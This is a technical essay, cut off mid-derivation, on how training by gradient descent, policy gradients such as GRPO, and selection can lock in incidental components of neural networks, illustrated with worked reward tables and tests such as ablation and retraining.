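# How incidental components become locked in during training

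## What is claimed and how it can be tested

Lock-in is a proposed side effect of training. Training improves a system through many small changes, and these can strengthen an incidental component, meaning one that was present when the system did well but did not cause that success. If later learning builds on the component, removing it lowers the system's score, and training may then keep it permanently, even if a system without it would do as well or better. A component is any separable part of a trained or evolved system, such as a single weight in a neural network, a feature that many weights compute together, a phrase that a language model habitually writes, a gene, or an amino acid.

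Lock-in has a counterpart in biology called entrenchment, in which a change that was once reversible becomes harmful to reverse after later changes. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, also draws on biology in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). She grants that the standard training algorithm is not literally evolution, but argues that a trained network, like an organism, is hard to explain without its history. Some of its features may be leftovers from an earlier stage, like the human tailbone. The comparison makes lock-in plausible but does not show that it happens. Components also persist for more ordinary reasons, and most of the work of testing for lock-in is distinguishing it from these.

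### Search by small steps

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights, which start out random. Engineers train a language model by having it repeatedly predict the next word in a vast body of text while an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights. Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), an interview with Saphra, puts the number of these adjustments in the trillions.

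The usual algorithm is gradient descent. A number, the loss, measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For each weight *w* the algorithm computes the slope of the loss *L*, that is, how fast *L* would rise or fall if *w* alone moved a little. It then shifts every weight a short way downhill:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. In practice the algorithm estimates the slope from a small random sample of the data, so where the weights go depends partly on chance.

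Reinforcement learning is used when there is no correct answer to copy. The system makes a complete attempt at a task, called a rollout, and receives a single number, the reward. Training then makes the choices in better-than-usual attempts more probable. The most common methods do this with a rule called the policy gradient, which weights every choice in an attempt by how well the whole attempt went. In selection, which needs no slope, a population of variants copies itself with small errors, and fitter variants leave more copies. Genetic algorithms are computer programs that do the same with candidate solutions to a problem, using a score in place of survival.

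All three procedures favour changes that bring immediate improvement, so they can stop at a local optimum. This is a state from which every small change makes things worse, although a better state may exist further away. Similarly, a walker in fog who only steps uphill will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even if there is a higher one beyond it.

### The claim in three steps

Lock-in begins with credit by co-occurrence, in which an update strengthens whatever was present in a rewarded attempt, including parts that contributed nothing. This happens because the reward does not identify which parts earned it.

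In the next step, entanglement, the rest of the system keeps changing while the component is present. Training keeps adjustments that raise the score, whether or not they would work without the component. Once it keeps some that wouldn't, useful computation depends on a component that was previously idle.

This makes the component load-bearing, meaning that removing it while leaving everything else unchanged lowers reward. The component is locked in if the search cannot reach an equally good or better solution without it.

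Schulz, Zarzycki and colleagues (2024), in *Layered entrenchment maintains essentiality in the evolution of Form I Rubisco complexes*, describe the same sequence in proteins, where the older parts of a complex accumulate mutations that are harmless only while a newly recruited part is present. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, clearly describe how this could happen in neural networks. A behaviour could form early and lose its use, but by then have so many connections with the rest of the network that removing it does lasting damage. They raised this as a reason to distrust certain experiments and did not claim to have found a case.

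### A quirk and its partner

An invented example with six states makes the argument exact. A quirk is either absent (q0) or present (q1); it might be a stock phrase that a model writes before each answer. A partner computation that could improve the answers is missing at first. It can arise in a version fitted to the quirk (c1), say one that gathers the facts of the question at the place where the phrase stands, or in a version fitted to the quirk's absence (c0). The average rewards are these:

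| | No partner | Partner c1 | Partner c0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirk absent (q0) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Quirk present (q1) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The quirk alone doesn't affect reward, which is 0.50 with or without it. But suppose a few early attempts that succeeded by luck contained the quirk, and training made it a habit. Adding c1 then raises reward to 0.70, while adding c0 lowers it to 0.45, so the search adds c1. From q1 with c1, removing the quirk gives 0.40, replacing c1 with c0 gives 0.45, and removing c1 gives 0.50. These are the only single changes available, and all of them lower reward, so the search stops. The best state is q0 with c0, which has a reward of 0.75. Reaching it requires both removing the quirk and replacing c1 with c0, and either change alone lowers reward by at least 0.25.

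If the quirk had been absent when the partner arose, the same search would have taken c0 and reached 0.75, so the outcome depended on chance. If the quirk is as likely to be present as absent at that moment, half of all runs end in the worse place. A search that sometimes tries two changes at once could still cross over, but rarely. If it tries each change independently on one step in a thousand, it tries both together on one step in a million. Lock-in therefore depends on both the component and the search procedure, and a search that tries larger combinations of changes may undo lock-in that a more limited search cannot.

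How much real training depends on such accidents has to be measured. Quanta Magazine quotes Saphra's view that small events early in training can set a model on a course from which it does not recover. In The Gradient, she describes text classifiers that she and her coauthors trained repeatedly from different random starts. Some runs became trapped in one region of the loss surface, while others moved on to a region whose models generalised better. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, gave pairs of small image networks identical starting weights, trained them on the same tasks in opposite orders, and then trained both on the same data. Sixteen of the 20 pairs met the criterion for equal performance, yet their internal representations still differed and they disagreed on about 3.1% of predictions. Training order therefore had a lasting effect, but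 this does not establish lock-in, because either network in such a pair may be as good as the other, and the comparison does not show that removing a particular component would harm the network.

### Four reasons why a quirk may stay

The simplest reason a quirk persists is that training does not push against it. In the example, dropping the quirk would not improve a system that has no partner, so no update moves toward removing it. The Gradient compares such side effects of training to junk DNA, which makes up most of the human genome without affecting the body.

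A quirk may also still earn reward directly. If the grader gives a language model's longer answers higher scores, padding will last as long as that bias does, and the fix is to change the grader.

Or the quirk may be useful in its own right, meaning that the best system with it does the task better than the best system without it. A component can become useful in this way even if it was incidental when training first strengthened it.

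A component is locked in when the system depends on it, an equally good or better system without it exists, and training cannot reach that system. A component can also persist for more than one reason, as when the grader slightly rewards a phrase that other computation also depends on.

### Four tests

Researchers can ablate the component (remove or neutralise it) in the finished system and measure the loss. They can also run the same ablation early and late in training, or reverse the component together with its partners. In a remove-and-retrain test, they remove the component, let the rest readapt, and compare the result with a system trained without the component from the start.

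To see what each can show, change a single number in the example. Let q0 with c0 be worth 0.60 instead of 0.75. Nothing without the quirk now reaches 0.70, so the quirk is worth having. The tests return these rewards in the two cases:

| Test | Quirk locked in | Quirk worth having |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation in the finished system | 0.70 → 0.40 | 0.70 → 0.40 |
| Ablation before any partner exists | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
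| Quirk and partner both reversed | 0.70 → 0.50 | 0.70 → 0.50 |
| Quirk removed, rest retrained | 0.70 → 0.75 | 0.70 → 0.60 |
| Trained without the quirk from the start | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Ablation cannot establish lock-in because it measures how badly the present system does without the component, while lock-in is a claim about how well a system trained without it would do. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) make the same objection to experiments on single neurons in *Selectivity considered harmful*. The network was trained with the neuron present, so the experiments don't show whether it ever needed to learn what the neuron does.

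### When the cost of ablation misleads

The measured drop in performance from damaging a component can be too large or too small. It is too large when the damage puts the system in conditions it never met in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using input pixels, though the reasoning also applies to internal components. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with a constant value. A network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% accuracy to 0.5%, but networks trained from scratch on the damaged photographs reached 63.53%. More than four fifths of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliarity of the damaged images, and the rest came from missing information.

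Removing a component to estimate its importance gives too low an estimate when other components compensate for the loss. Leavitt and Morcos point out that several neurons may carry the same information, so that removing any one of them has little effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports cases in language models where removing one attention layer (a stage at which the model moves information between words) led a later attention layer to contribute more, partly compensating for the loss.

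*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) traces such compensation to counterweights, components that already push against the ablated one in the intact model. Removing the ablated component's signal also weakens this opposing push, so the net loss looks small. The paper describes each ablation by a dose λ, which is +1 when the signal is intact, 0 when it is gone and −1 when it is reversed. Within that range, a downstream component's contribution to the answer follows the line *own* + γλ, with γ negative for a counterweight. Of 81 downstream components in four language models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Setting a component to zero, to its average, or to its value on some other input delivers different doses, so these three common ablation methods can give three different measured losses for the same component.

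An ablation may also fail to remove its target. Many experiments delete a single direction in a network's internal activity, the one from which a simple decoder, called a probe, reads some quantity. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) fitted a new probe after each such deletion. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked, including one where accuracy was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after refitting, because the information was also available elsewhere in the activity. Jiang then deleted further directions until no probe of this kind could beat chance. Two pretrained models lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their relative accuracy, compared with under 0.03 for random deletions of the same size.

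Ablation can still rule out lock-in. If thoroughly removing a component does not hurt performance, the model does not depend on it, so the component cannot be locked in.

### Adding history and partners

Repeating the ablation at several points in training shows when the model came to depend on the component. Removing a component that was useful or directly rewarded from the start should hurt performance early in training, whereas removing one that was incidental and became entangled later should have little effect at first and a larger one afterwards.

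Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, applied this to Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from throughout training. In the version with 160 million weights, they identified 51 features that stayed recognisable across most of the copies, 37 of them present by step 1,000 of 143,000. Removing all 51 from the finished model raised its loss by 0.90 nats, from about 2.9. Removing a similar number of equally broad features with shorter histories raised it by 0.57 nats, and removing narrow ones had almost no effect. The increase in loss from removing the 51 features grew over training, apart from a dip at one late copy. Giving each feature the direction of influence it had at step 1,000 raised the finished model's loss by 0.96 nats, about as much as removing the features, so their later form mattered too.

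That is good evidence of growing dependence. But the model's loss still exceeded 5 nats at step 1,000, and any ablation does little further harm to a model that predicts so badly. The experiment also did not retrain the model without the features, so it does not rule out that they are simply the right ones for predicting text.

Reversing a component together with its partners shows whether it is needed only because of them. In the example, removing the quirk makes performance 0.30 worse while c1 is in place and has no effect once c1 has gone. The difference between these two effects measures the entanglement. Geneticists call this pattern epistasis, meaning that one mutation's effect depends on which others are present. Removing a component that contributes independently would have the same effect either way. The test requires a complete list of partners, which nobody has for a large network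 and biologists seldom have for a protein. When Schulz and colleagues reverted 14 sites in a reconstructed ancestor of the photosynthetic enzyme Rubisco, the protein stayed dissolved without its partner subunit but still could not work without it.

### Removing, retraining and training without

Only the last test checks for the alternative system, and its two halves can give different results. If a system trained without the component from the start matches the original, a good solution without the component exists. If the original also recovers after removal and retraining, the component itself was the obstacle. If it does not recover, the component's partners may be locked in as well. Retraining can also succeed where training without the component fails, because a component may be necessary for reaching a solution but dispensable afterwards. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra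 gives the example of webbing that serves for gliding before an animal can evolve wings.

The retrained system has had extra training, so the control should be the intact system after the same amount of further training.

Chen and colleagues ran the trained-without half of the test on a structure that looked important from ablation. Language models that learn by filling in hidden words develop attention heads, small units within the attention layers, that focus on grammatically related words. Earlier work had found that pruning these heads did more damage than pruning others. Chen and colleagues added a penalty to the loss that discouraged this structure. After 100,000 steps, the normal model had a loss of 1.77 and an accuracy of 0.74 on a grammar test, while a model trained with the penalty throughout had a loss of 2.02 and an accuracy of 0.67. On this evidence, the structure is useful in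 its own right. However, applying the penalty only during the first 3,000 steps gave a loss of 1.75, slightly better than normal, though the advantage faded in longer runs. When the penalty lasted past about 6,000 steps, where a competing strategy took hold, the grammatical structure no longer formed in its usual burst, even after the penalty ended. This resembles the forked path of the quirk example in a real network, except that the structure most runs acquire is the better one.

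Comparing runs that differ by chance would take less training than deliberately suppressing the structure, but here it would have been misleading. *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* reports no significant correlation between the strength of the grammatical structure and either loss or grammatical ability across 25 models trained from different random starts. The natural variation may have been too small to show the effect that suppression revealed.

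Class selectivity gave the opposite result. Many neurons in image classifiers respond strongly to one class of picture, such as cats. Leavitt and Morcos penalised this selectivity during training. In one network, test accuracy rose by over 2%. In another, they cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and when they cut it nearly to zero, accuracy fell by about 2%. Training thus produces selectivity that the networks can largely do without, although observers had often assumed it was how the networks work. These results don't establish whether selectivity persists through lock-in. Earlier ablation studies disagreed about whether networks rely on selective neurons at all, and Leavitt and Morcos measured accuracy on unseen images, whereas training reduces loss on the training images. If a feature helps with the training images but hurts on new ones, training keeps it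 because it still reduces that loss.

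## How training credits components that only accompany success

Credit by co-occurrence is the first step of lock-in. It happens because the policy gradient spreads one reward over a whole rollout, which for a language model may be thousands of words long. Supervised learning provides more information, since every example comes with its correct answer, but a network can still learn features that have nothing to do with success.

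### One reward for every token

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, derived the policy gradient in a general form and called the resulting family of algorithms REINFORCE. Let π(*y*) be the probability that the model produces rollout *y*, and *R*(*y*) the reward for it. Training aims to increase the average reward,

*J* = Σ π(*y*) *R*(*y*),

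where the sum runs over all possible rollouts. Nobody can compute this sum for a language model, because there are far too many rollouts. But the slope of π(*y*) with respect to a weight *w* equals π(*y*) times the slope of log π(*y*), so

∂*J*/∂*w* = Σ π(*y*) *R*(*y*) · ∂log π(*y*)/∂*w*

The right-hand side is an average over rollouts, each weighted by how likely the model is to produce it, so averaging over a few sampled rollouts estimates the slope correctly on average. Subtracting a fixed baseline *b* from the reward doesn't change that average. The probabilities always sum to 1, so the extra term is *b* times the slope of a constant, which is zero.

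A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and log π(*y*) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens. One rollout therefore contributes

(*R* − *b*) × [∂log π(*y*₁)/∂*w* + ∂log π(*y*₂ | *y*₁)/∂*w* + …]

The factor *R* − *b* is the advantage, which measures how much better the rollout did than the baseline. It multiplies every token's term equally, whether the token belonged to the key step of a proof or to a habitual "Let's see". Williams reported that the multi-step version of REINFORCE was especially slow, and attributed this to its "essentially spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same formula for present-day language models and describes identifying which tokens were responsible for success as an active research problem.

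*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used variant, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same question, and their average reward serves as the baseline. Rollout *i* then has the advantage

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

and every token in the rollout receives this value. GRPO also limits how far one update can change a token's probability and adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The calculations below leave both out and assume rollouts of equal length.

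### Eight rollouts and a stock phrase

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question, and the four correct ones get a reward of 1 and the four wrong ones get 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. A stock phrase that has no effect on the answer appears in three of the correct attempts and one of the wrong ones.

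Let *p* be the probability of the phrase, so its log-odds is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). By Williams's formula for a unit that is either on or off, the slope of the log-probability with respect to the log-odds is 1 − *p* when the phrase occurs and −*p* when it does not. The four correct rollouts contribute 3(1 − *p*) − *p*, or 3 − 4*p*. The four wrong ones contribute −(1 − *p*) + 3*p*, or −1 + 4*p*. The total is +2 for any *p*, so the update makes the phrase more likely. With a step size of 0.1 and a starting probability of 50%, the phrase's probability rises to about 55%.

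On average, a phrase that is independent of reward gets no credit at all. It occurs with probability *p* and contributes 1 − *p* when it does, and it is absent with probability 1 − *p* and contributes −*p*, so the two cases cancel. But a group of eight is a small sample. Four occurrences can fall among eight rollouts in 70 ways, all equally likely if the phrase has nothing to do with success:

| Occurrences in correct rollouts | Credit to the phrase | Ways out of 70 |
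|---|---|---|
| 4 | +4 | 1 |
| 3 | +2 | 16 |
| 2 | 0 | 36 |
| 1 | −2 | 16 |
| 0 | −4 | 1 |

The phrase has a 17/70 chance (about 24%) of receiving +2 or more, and the same chance of receiving −2 or less. In almost half of all groups, then, training changes the frequency of a phrase that makes no difference.

Incidental components can receive more credit on hard questions, because the group's standard deviation is smaller when few rollouts are correct. If only one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and that of each wrong rollout is −0.38. Anything that occurs only in the correct rollout receives the full +2.65. In a group of 64 with a single success, that advantage rises to +7.94. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes questions with nearly all answers right or nearly all wrong in its discussion of GRPO's biases.

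In GRPO, the advantages in a group sum to zero, so a phrase that occurs in every rollout receives zero net credit. Chance can raise or lower a phrase's frequency while only some rollouts contain it, but once they all do, there is nothing to compare it with, and GRPO neither strengthens nor weakens it.

### When phrase and success share a cause

Chance credit doesn't consistently push a phrase's frequency up or down, but a phrase can also become steadily more common if it shares a cause with success. Suppose that half of the rollouts begin with a plan. Those with a plan are correct three quarters of the time and contain the phrase three quarters of the time. For those without a plan, both figures are one quarter. Within each group, the phrase makes no difference to success.

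The phrase now occurs in 62.5% of correct rollouts and 37.5% of wrong ones. In a group with four of each, an average of 2.5 correct rollouts and 1.5 wrong ones contain it, a surplus of 1. Over 100 such groups, the total surplus averages 100. If the phrase instead occurred at random in half of all rollouts, the total would average zero, with a standard deviation of about 14.

Despite this correlation, the policy gradient still gives the phrase zero credit on average, because the update compares each occurrence with the probability that the model gave the phrase at that point in the text. That probability is three quarters after a plan and one quarter otherwise. The whole surplus goes to the plan. Yet the phrase becomes more common because training makes plans more common. If every rollout came to begin with a plan, the phrase would go from 50% of rollouts to 75%, with no change in its probability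 after a plan.

In a neural network the connection may be even closer, because the same weights can make both the plan and the phrase more likely. An update that strengthens those weights because plans work will also make the phrase more likely. Geneticists and users of genetic algorithms use the term hitchhiking for the similar process in which a neutral or harmful variant spreads along with a beneficial one. In language models, this process may be one source of vestigial reasoning, which is text that a model keeps writing even though its answers do not depend on it.

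More data averages out the credit a component receives by chance, but it also gives training more opportunities to strengthen a component that accompanies success only because both have the same cause.

Experiments with random rewards complicate the claim that chance has no direction. Language models can improve even when a coin toss decides each reward, although every behaviour then has zero average credit in the calculation above and one would expect the model to change without improving. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) examines why. One of its experiments trained two saved copies of the OLMo 2 model with 7 billion weights, one from the end of pre-training and the other from 5 billion tokens later, on the same rollouts with the same rewards, and the outcomes differed. In another experiment, a single saved copy improved little when trained on prompts made entirely of random tokens,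 but responded differently when only the question was random and the cues to the task remained.

The zero average applies to a single update under an idealised rule. A real run makes many updates to weights that each affect many behaviours, and these experiments indicate that the starting model helps determine the effect of the noise. An idle phrase might therefore consistently become more likely in one model but not in another, although the experiments tracked performance rather than phrases.

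### How sampling amplifies early luck

Each update also changes which rollouts the model produces next. If a phrase becomes more likely by chance, it appears more often in the next batch. This can make a temporary fluctuation permanent even if the average credit stays at zero.

Williams discusses a rule simple enough to show this exactly. A learner chooses between two actions, here writing the phrase or leaving it out, and after each attempt shifts the probability *p* of the phrase by

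Δ*p* = ρ *r* (*y* − *p*)

where ρ is the step size, *r* the reward, and *y* is 1 if the phrase occurred and 0 if it did not. Let *p* be 0.1 and ρ also 0.1. A rewarded attempt with the phrase raises *p* to 0.19, while one without it lowers *p* to 0.09. The first happens a tenth of the time and the second nine tenths, so the average remains 0.1. But *p* itself cannot stay there. Williams notes that this rule is known to settle on a single action with probability 1, which means that *p* ends at either 0 or 1. Since its average never changes, it must end at 1 in a tenth of all runs. An idle phrase that starts in 10% of rollouts thus has a 10% chance of becoming universal and a 90% chance of vanishing.

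The same rule can settle on a worse action. Williams compares it to a random walk between two barriers that is biased toward one but sometimes ends at the other. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed how much this depends on the baseline. They studied natural policy gradient, a variant that measures step size by how much the model's choices change rather than how much its weights change. Unlike ordinary policy gradient, it does not slow down as a preference becomes strong.

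In the simplest case Chung and colleagues studied, one action earns 1 and the other 0. With a baseline of −1, even the action that earns 0 does better than the baseline, so choosing it makes it more likely to be chosen again. They ran this 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes, and 5%, 14% and 22% of runs settled on the worse action, from the smallest step size to the largest. They also proved that for any negative baseline there is a positive probability of choosing the worse action forever. A baseline between 0 and 1 removes the problem, because every update then favours the better action.

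Training can commit permanently to an inferior action even when the baseline minimizes the noise in the updates. Chung and colleagues proved this for three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The baseline with the least noise may lie below 0.7, and each choice of the second-best action then makes that action more likely. With any baseline between 0.7 and 1, the updates are noisier, but training reaches the best action with probability 1.

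Whether a model can become trapped depends on how quickly it stops trying alternatives. Suppose a model keeps choosing the worse of two actions, and its chance of trying the better one is 0.1 on the next attempt, then 0.01, then 0.001, and so on. The probability that it never tries the better action is 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 × …, or about 0.89. If the chance instead falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and so on, the probability that it hasn't tried the better action after *T* attempts is 1/(*T* + 1). This shrinks to zero as *T* grows, so the model is certain to try the better action eventually.

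Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned this idea into a general condition. They defined an algorithm's committal rate as how quickly the total probability of all other actions falls if it samples one action forever. A rate of κ means that this probability falls like 1/*t*^κ after *t* steps. An algorithm is guaranteed to reach the best action only if its rate is at most 1 for every inferior action. Ordinary policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1 and reaches the best action. Natural policy gradient without a baseline has an infinite rate and can commit permanently to any action.

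Mei and colleagues proved that an algorithm with no outside information about the best action cannot both be certain to reach it and have a chance of converging faster than 1/*t*. They suggest that this trade-off explains why practical reinforcement learning gives such different results from different random starts, and why it helps to keep the best of several runs. For instance, if each run has a 20% chance of failing, five independent runs will all fail only about three times in 10,000.

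These theorems assume that the learner makes a single choice and receives positive rewards without noise, though Mei and colleagues extend some of them to problems with several steps. Chung and colleagues tested a longer task in a simulated building with four rooms, where nearby goals were worth 0.3 and 0.6 and a distant one was worth 1. Lower baselines made the learner's choices predictable sooner and its results worse. With the lowest baseline, it settled on behaviour that reached no goal.

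The results apply only partly to language models. Mei and colleagues describe PPO, from which GRPO derives, as based on natural policy gradient, the version at risk. However, GRPO's baseline is the average reward of current attempts, which resembles the value function, the current model's expected reward. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that natural policy gradient can be guaranteed to reach the best action when the value function is the baseline, again for rewards without noise. GRPO also stops strengthening a choice once every rollout in the group makes it and earns the same reward, because all the advantages are then zero. This prevents runaway reinforcement, but it does nothing to reverse the choice.

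Two common measures counteract commitment to one option. One is to sample some attempts from a distribution that keeps every option reasonably likely and to correct the updates for the difference. Chung and colleagues proved that this leads to the best action with any bounded baseline, even when rewards are noisy, provided the probability of the rarest option does not fall too fast. The other is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which *DeepSeekMath* used. If the reference model rarely wrote the phrase, the penalty discourages it. But in one version of the method, *DeepSeekMath* replaced the reference model with the current one at the start of each round. The new reference then includes any habit acquired in the first round, and the penalty discourages dropping it.

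Commitment resembles premature convergence in genetic algorithms, where a population loses its variety before it finds a good solution. It differs from lock-in because a learner committed to an inferior action could improve with a single change but no longer tries it. Ablating such a habit would raise reward.

### Features that say nothing about the answer

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Contamination* that a simple kind of network learns features that do not help, even under supervised learning.

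They considered inputs that belong to one of two classes, with label *y* equal to +1 or −1. Each input is a sum of features, which are perpendicular directions *m*ⱼ in the space of inputs:

*x* = Σ(core) *y* *z*ⱼ *m*ⱼ + Σ *z*ⱼ *m*ⱼ

The strengths *z*ⱼ are random numbers between 0 and 1, independent of the label and of one another. A core feature changes sign with the label, so the core features suffice to classify every input correctly. Background features carry no information about the label. Zhang and colleagues then defined a test in which the background strengths lie between −1 and 0 and the core features are unchanged. This change would not affect the output of a network that used only core features.

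The network has one hidden layer of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the input and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. When a neuron whose output counts in favour of class +1 is active on an example, gradient descent adds a small multiple of the input to the neuron's weights if the example is from class +1, and subtracts one if it is from class −1.

For a core feature the two updates work together, because subtracting a negative amount is the same as adding a positive one. For a background feature they oppose each other and would cancel if the neuron were active equally often on both classes. But as the neuron learns the core features, it becomes active on class +1 and silent on class −1. The subtractions stop, the additions continue, and the background feature builds up in the neuron's weights. Zhang and colleagues express the push toward background feature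 *j* as proportional to

E[(1 for the neuron's own class, −1 for the other) × (1 if the neuron is active, otherwise 0) × *z*ⱼ]

where E stands for the average over training examples. Suppose that the average strength is 0.5, that each class makes up half of the examples, and that activity is roughly independent of this one feature. A neuron active on half of each class receives no push. One active on 95% of its own class and 5% of the other receives 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05), or 0.225. The feature is as uninformative as before, and only the neuron's selectivity has changed.

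For networks with many features, Theorem 4.1 shows that after enough training steps, a constant fraction of the neurons are active on almost every example of one class and on a vanishing share of the other. By Theorem 4.2, these neurons then have substantial weight on both core and background features, and the two totals are comparable apart from logarithmic factors. Theorem 4.3 shows that the network's loss approaches zero on the training distribution but stays high on the shifted test, because background features that added to a neuron's activity in training subtract from it in the test. This happens even though training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights that one might expect to remove anything useless.

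Theorem 4.4 identifies the cause by removing the nonlinearity that makes neurons selective. Each neuron then passes on its weighted sum unchanged, whether positive or negative, so it responds to both classes and the two updates cancel. Its weight on any background feature stays about as small as the random initial values. Neurons therefore learn the useless features because of the nonlinearity, and those features need not correlate with the label.

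That separates the result from the more familiar problem of spurious correlations, where a feature predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied the familiar problem with artificial data in which a simple feature matched the label in, for example, 90% of cases and a more complex one always matched it. The network relied on the simple feature first and kept it after learning the complex one. The simple feature was not incidental, since it had lowered the loss early in training. Separate groups of neurons handled the two features, so it was easy to reduce the network's reliance on the simple one by retraining only the last layer on balanced data. In the network of Zhang and colleagues, the useless feature shares neurons with the useful ones, so deleting those neurons would also remove core features.

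Evidence from larger networks is less direct. Zhang and colleagues started from CLIP, an image model known for coping well with unfamiliar kinds of pictures. They trained a randomly initialized network of the same design to reproduce CLIP's internal representation of each image, a procedure called distillation. They repeated this for six pretrained models and tested on eight sets of shifted data. The copies did about as well as the originals on images like those in training, but on shifted versions of the ImageNet photographs they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the originals. They did worse still on wildlife pictures and on a collection of drawings, paintings and other styles.

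Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain this gap, because any in CLIP's representation should affect the original and the copy alike. The gap may have a simpler explanation. Many functions agree with CLIP on the training images and differ elsewhere, and training on those images alone does not steer the copy towards the right one. Feature contamination may describe which wrong function the copy learns. In support of this, the distilled networks' neurons were much more selective than those of random networks, as the theory requires. When Zhang and colleagues added red pixels, unrelated to the labels, around the pictures in a small image dataset, the features a deep network learned clearly changed colour when visualised. They conjecture that pretraining on varied data leads a network to represent background features linearly, which would reduce the contamination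 without removing the features.

The theorems prove that a network can learn useless features along with useful ones and that this does harm when the data change. They do not prove that removing the useless features would raise the training loss. Removing them might raise it, since on training examples they add to the activity of neurons that give the right answer. But the core features are enough for a perfect classifier, and the proof does not rule out further training reaching one. Feature contamination is strong evidence for the first step toward lock-in, but it does not establish whether the later steps follow.

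### What finer credit can change

Sampling more rollouts per question is the most direct way to reduce chance credit. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64. If 32 of these are correct and an idle phrase occurs in 32 of them, the probability that at least three quarters of the occurrences fall in correct rollouts is about 1 in 15,000, compared with 17 in 70 for a group of eight. The typical chance credit per rollout falls with the square root of the group size, so eight times as many rollouts reduce it by a factor of 2.8. Larger groups don't remove the credit a phrase gets from accompanying plans. Such a phrase occurs in 62.5% of correct rollouts at any group size, and a larger group only makes the estimate of the plan's advantage more precise.

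Another approach is to estimate the chance of success from points partway through the rollout and credit each step with the change it makes. In the planning example, writing a plan raises the chance from 0.50 to 0.75, so it is credited with 0.25. Adding the phrase leaves the chance at 0.75, so it gets no credit. Such estimates take a lot of computation. One method samples several completions from the points before and after the phrase, but with eight from each, the estimated difference has a standard deviation of 0.22, almost as large as the effect of the plan. With 64 from each, it is still 0.08. Another method trains a second network to predict success. *DeepSeekMath* omitted this network because it takes about as much memory and computation as the model itself, and because it is hard to learn accurate predictions for earlier tokens when the reward arrives only at the last one.

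With process rewards, a separate grader scores every step of a solution. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* tried, each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. A phrase in the third step therefore gets no credit for a good first step, but it still shares the credit for the rest of its own step and everything after it. The grader may also give higher scores to steps that contain the phrase, in which case the phrase earns reward directly.

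In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried to assign credit to individual tokens. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) starts from the observation that giving every token the same advantage can make the updates noisier. *Grad2Reward* (2026) deals with open-ended tasks, where another language model judges the whole response. The method converts that single judgement into a reward for each token.

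*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) goes further by penalizing unimportant text. It scores tokens by their importance for the final answer and lowers the reward when a response contains too many unimportant ones compared with a reference response. This can discourage harmless phrases that would otherwise persist because nothing penalizes them. However, the penalty applies only to the total amount of unimportant text, so a short habitual phrase may survive if the model cuts unimportant text elsewhere.

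The tokens that most affect an answer are not always the ones training should reinforce most. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) replaced tokens at points where the model was uncertain what to write next. Replacements near the beginning of a solution changed the final accuracy considerably, while those near the end had little effect. Yet when training gave extra reward to some positions, favouring later tokens produced better models than favouring earlier ones or treating all positions alike.

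Finer credit assignment works best before anything depends on the component. An exact estimate gives an idle phrase zero credit, so it doesn't push training to make the phrase a habit. Once a partner computation has come to depend on the phrase, the exact estimate is no longer zero. In the six-state example, removing the quirk while its fitted partner is in place lowers performance by 0.30, so perfect credit assignment would give the quirk a credit of 0.30. That credit is correct for the current system, but it would lead training to strengthen the quirk even though a better system without it exists.

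## Why a component can become costly to remove

Once other parts of a system have adjusted to an incidental component, removing it does damage. How much of that damage is permanent depends on how well the remaining parts can readjust. Near an optimum, a short calculation gives the amount that readjustment would repair. But this calculation cannot determine whether the component is locked in, because that also depends on more distant solutions and on what keeps training from reaching them.

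### Two costs of removal

Suppose that training has brought a network to a local minimum of the loss. The slope there is zero in every direction, so the effect of a small change depends on curvature. If δ lists the changes to all the weights, the loss rises by approximately

Δ*L* ≈ ½ δᵀ*H*δ

*H* is the Hessian, a matrix with one entry for each pair of weights. A diagonal entry measures how sharply the loss curves when one weight moves alone. An off-diagonal entry measures the coupling between two weights, or how much changing one alters the loss's slope along the other.

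Let the component be a single weight, and let *d* be the change that deletes it. Write *a* for its own curvature, *D* for the curvature matrix of all the other weights, and *b* for the row of couplings between it and them. If the other weights stay frozen, then

frozen cost = ½ *a* *d*²

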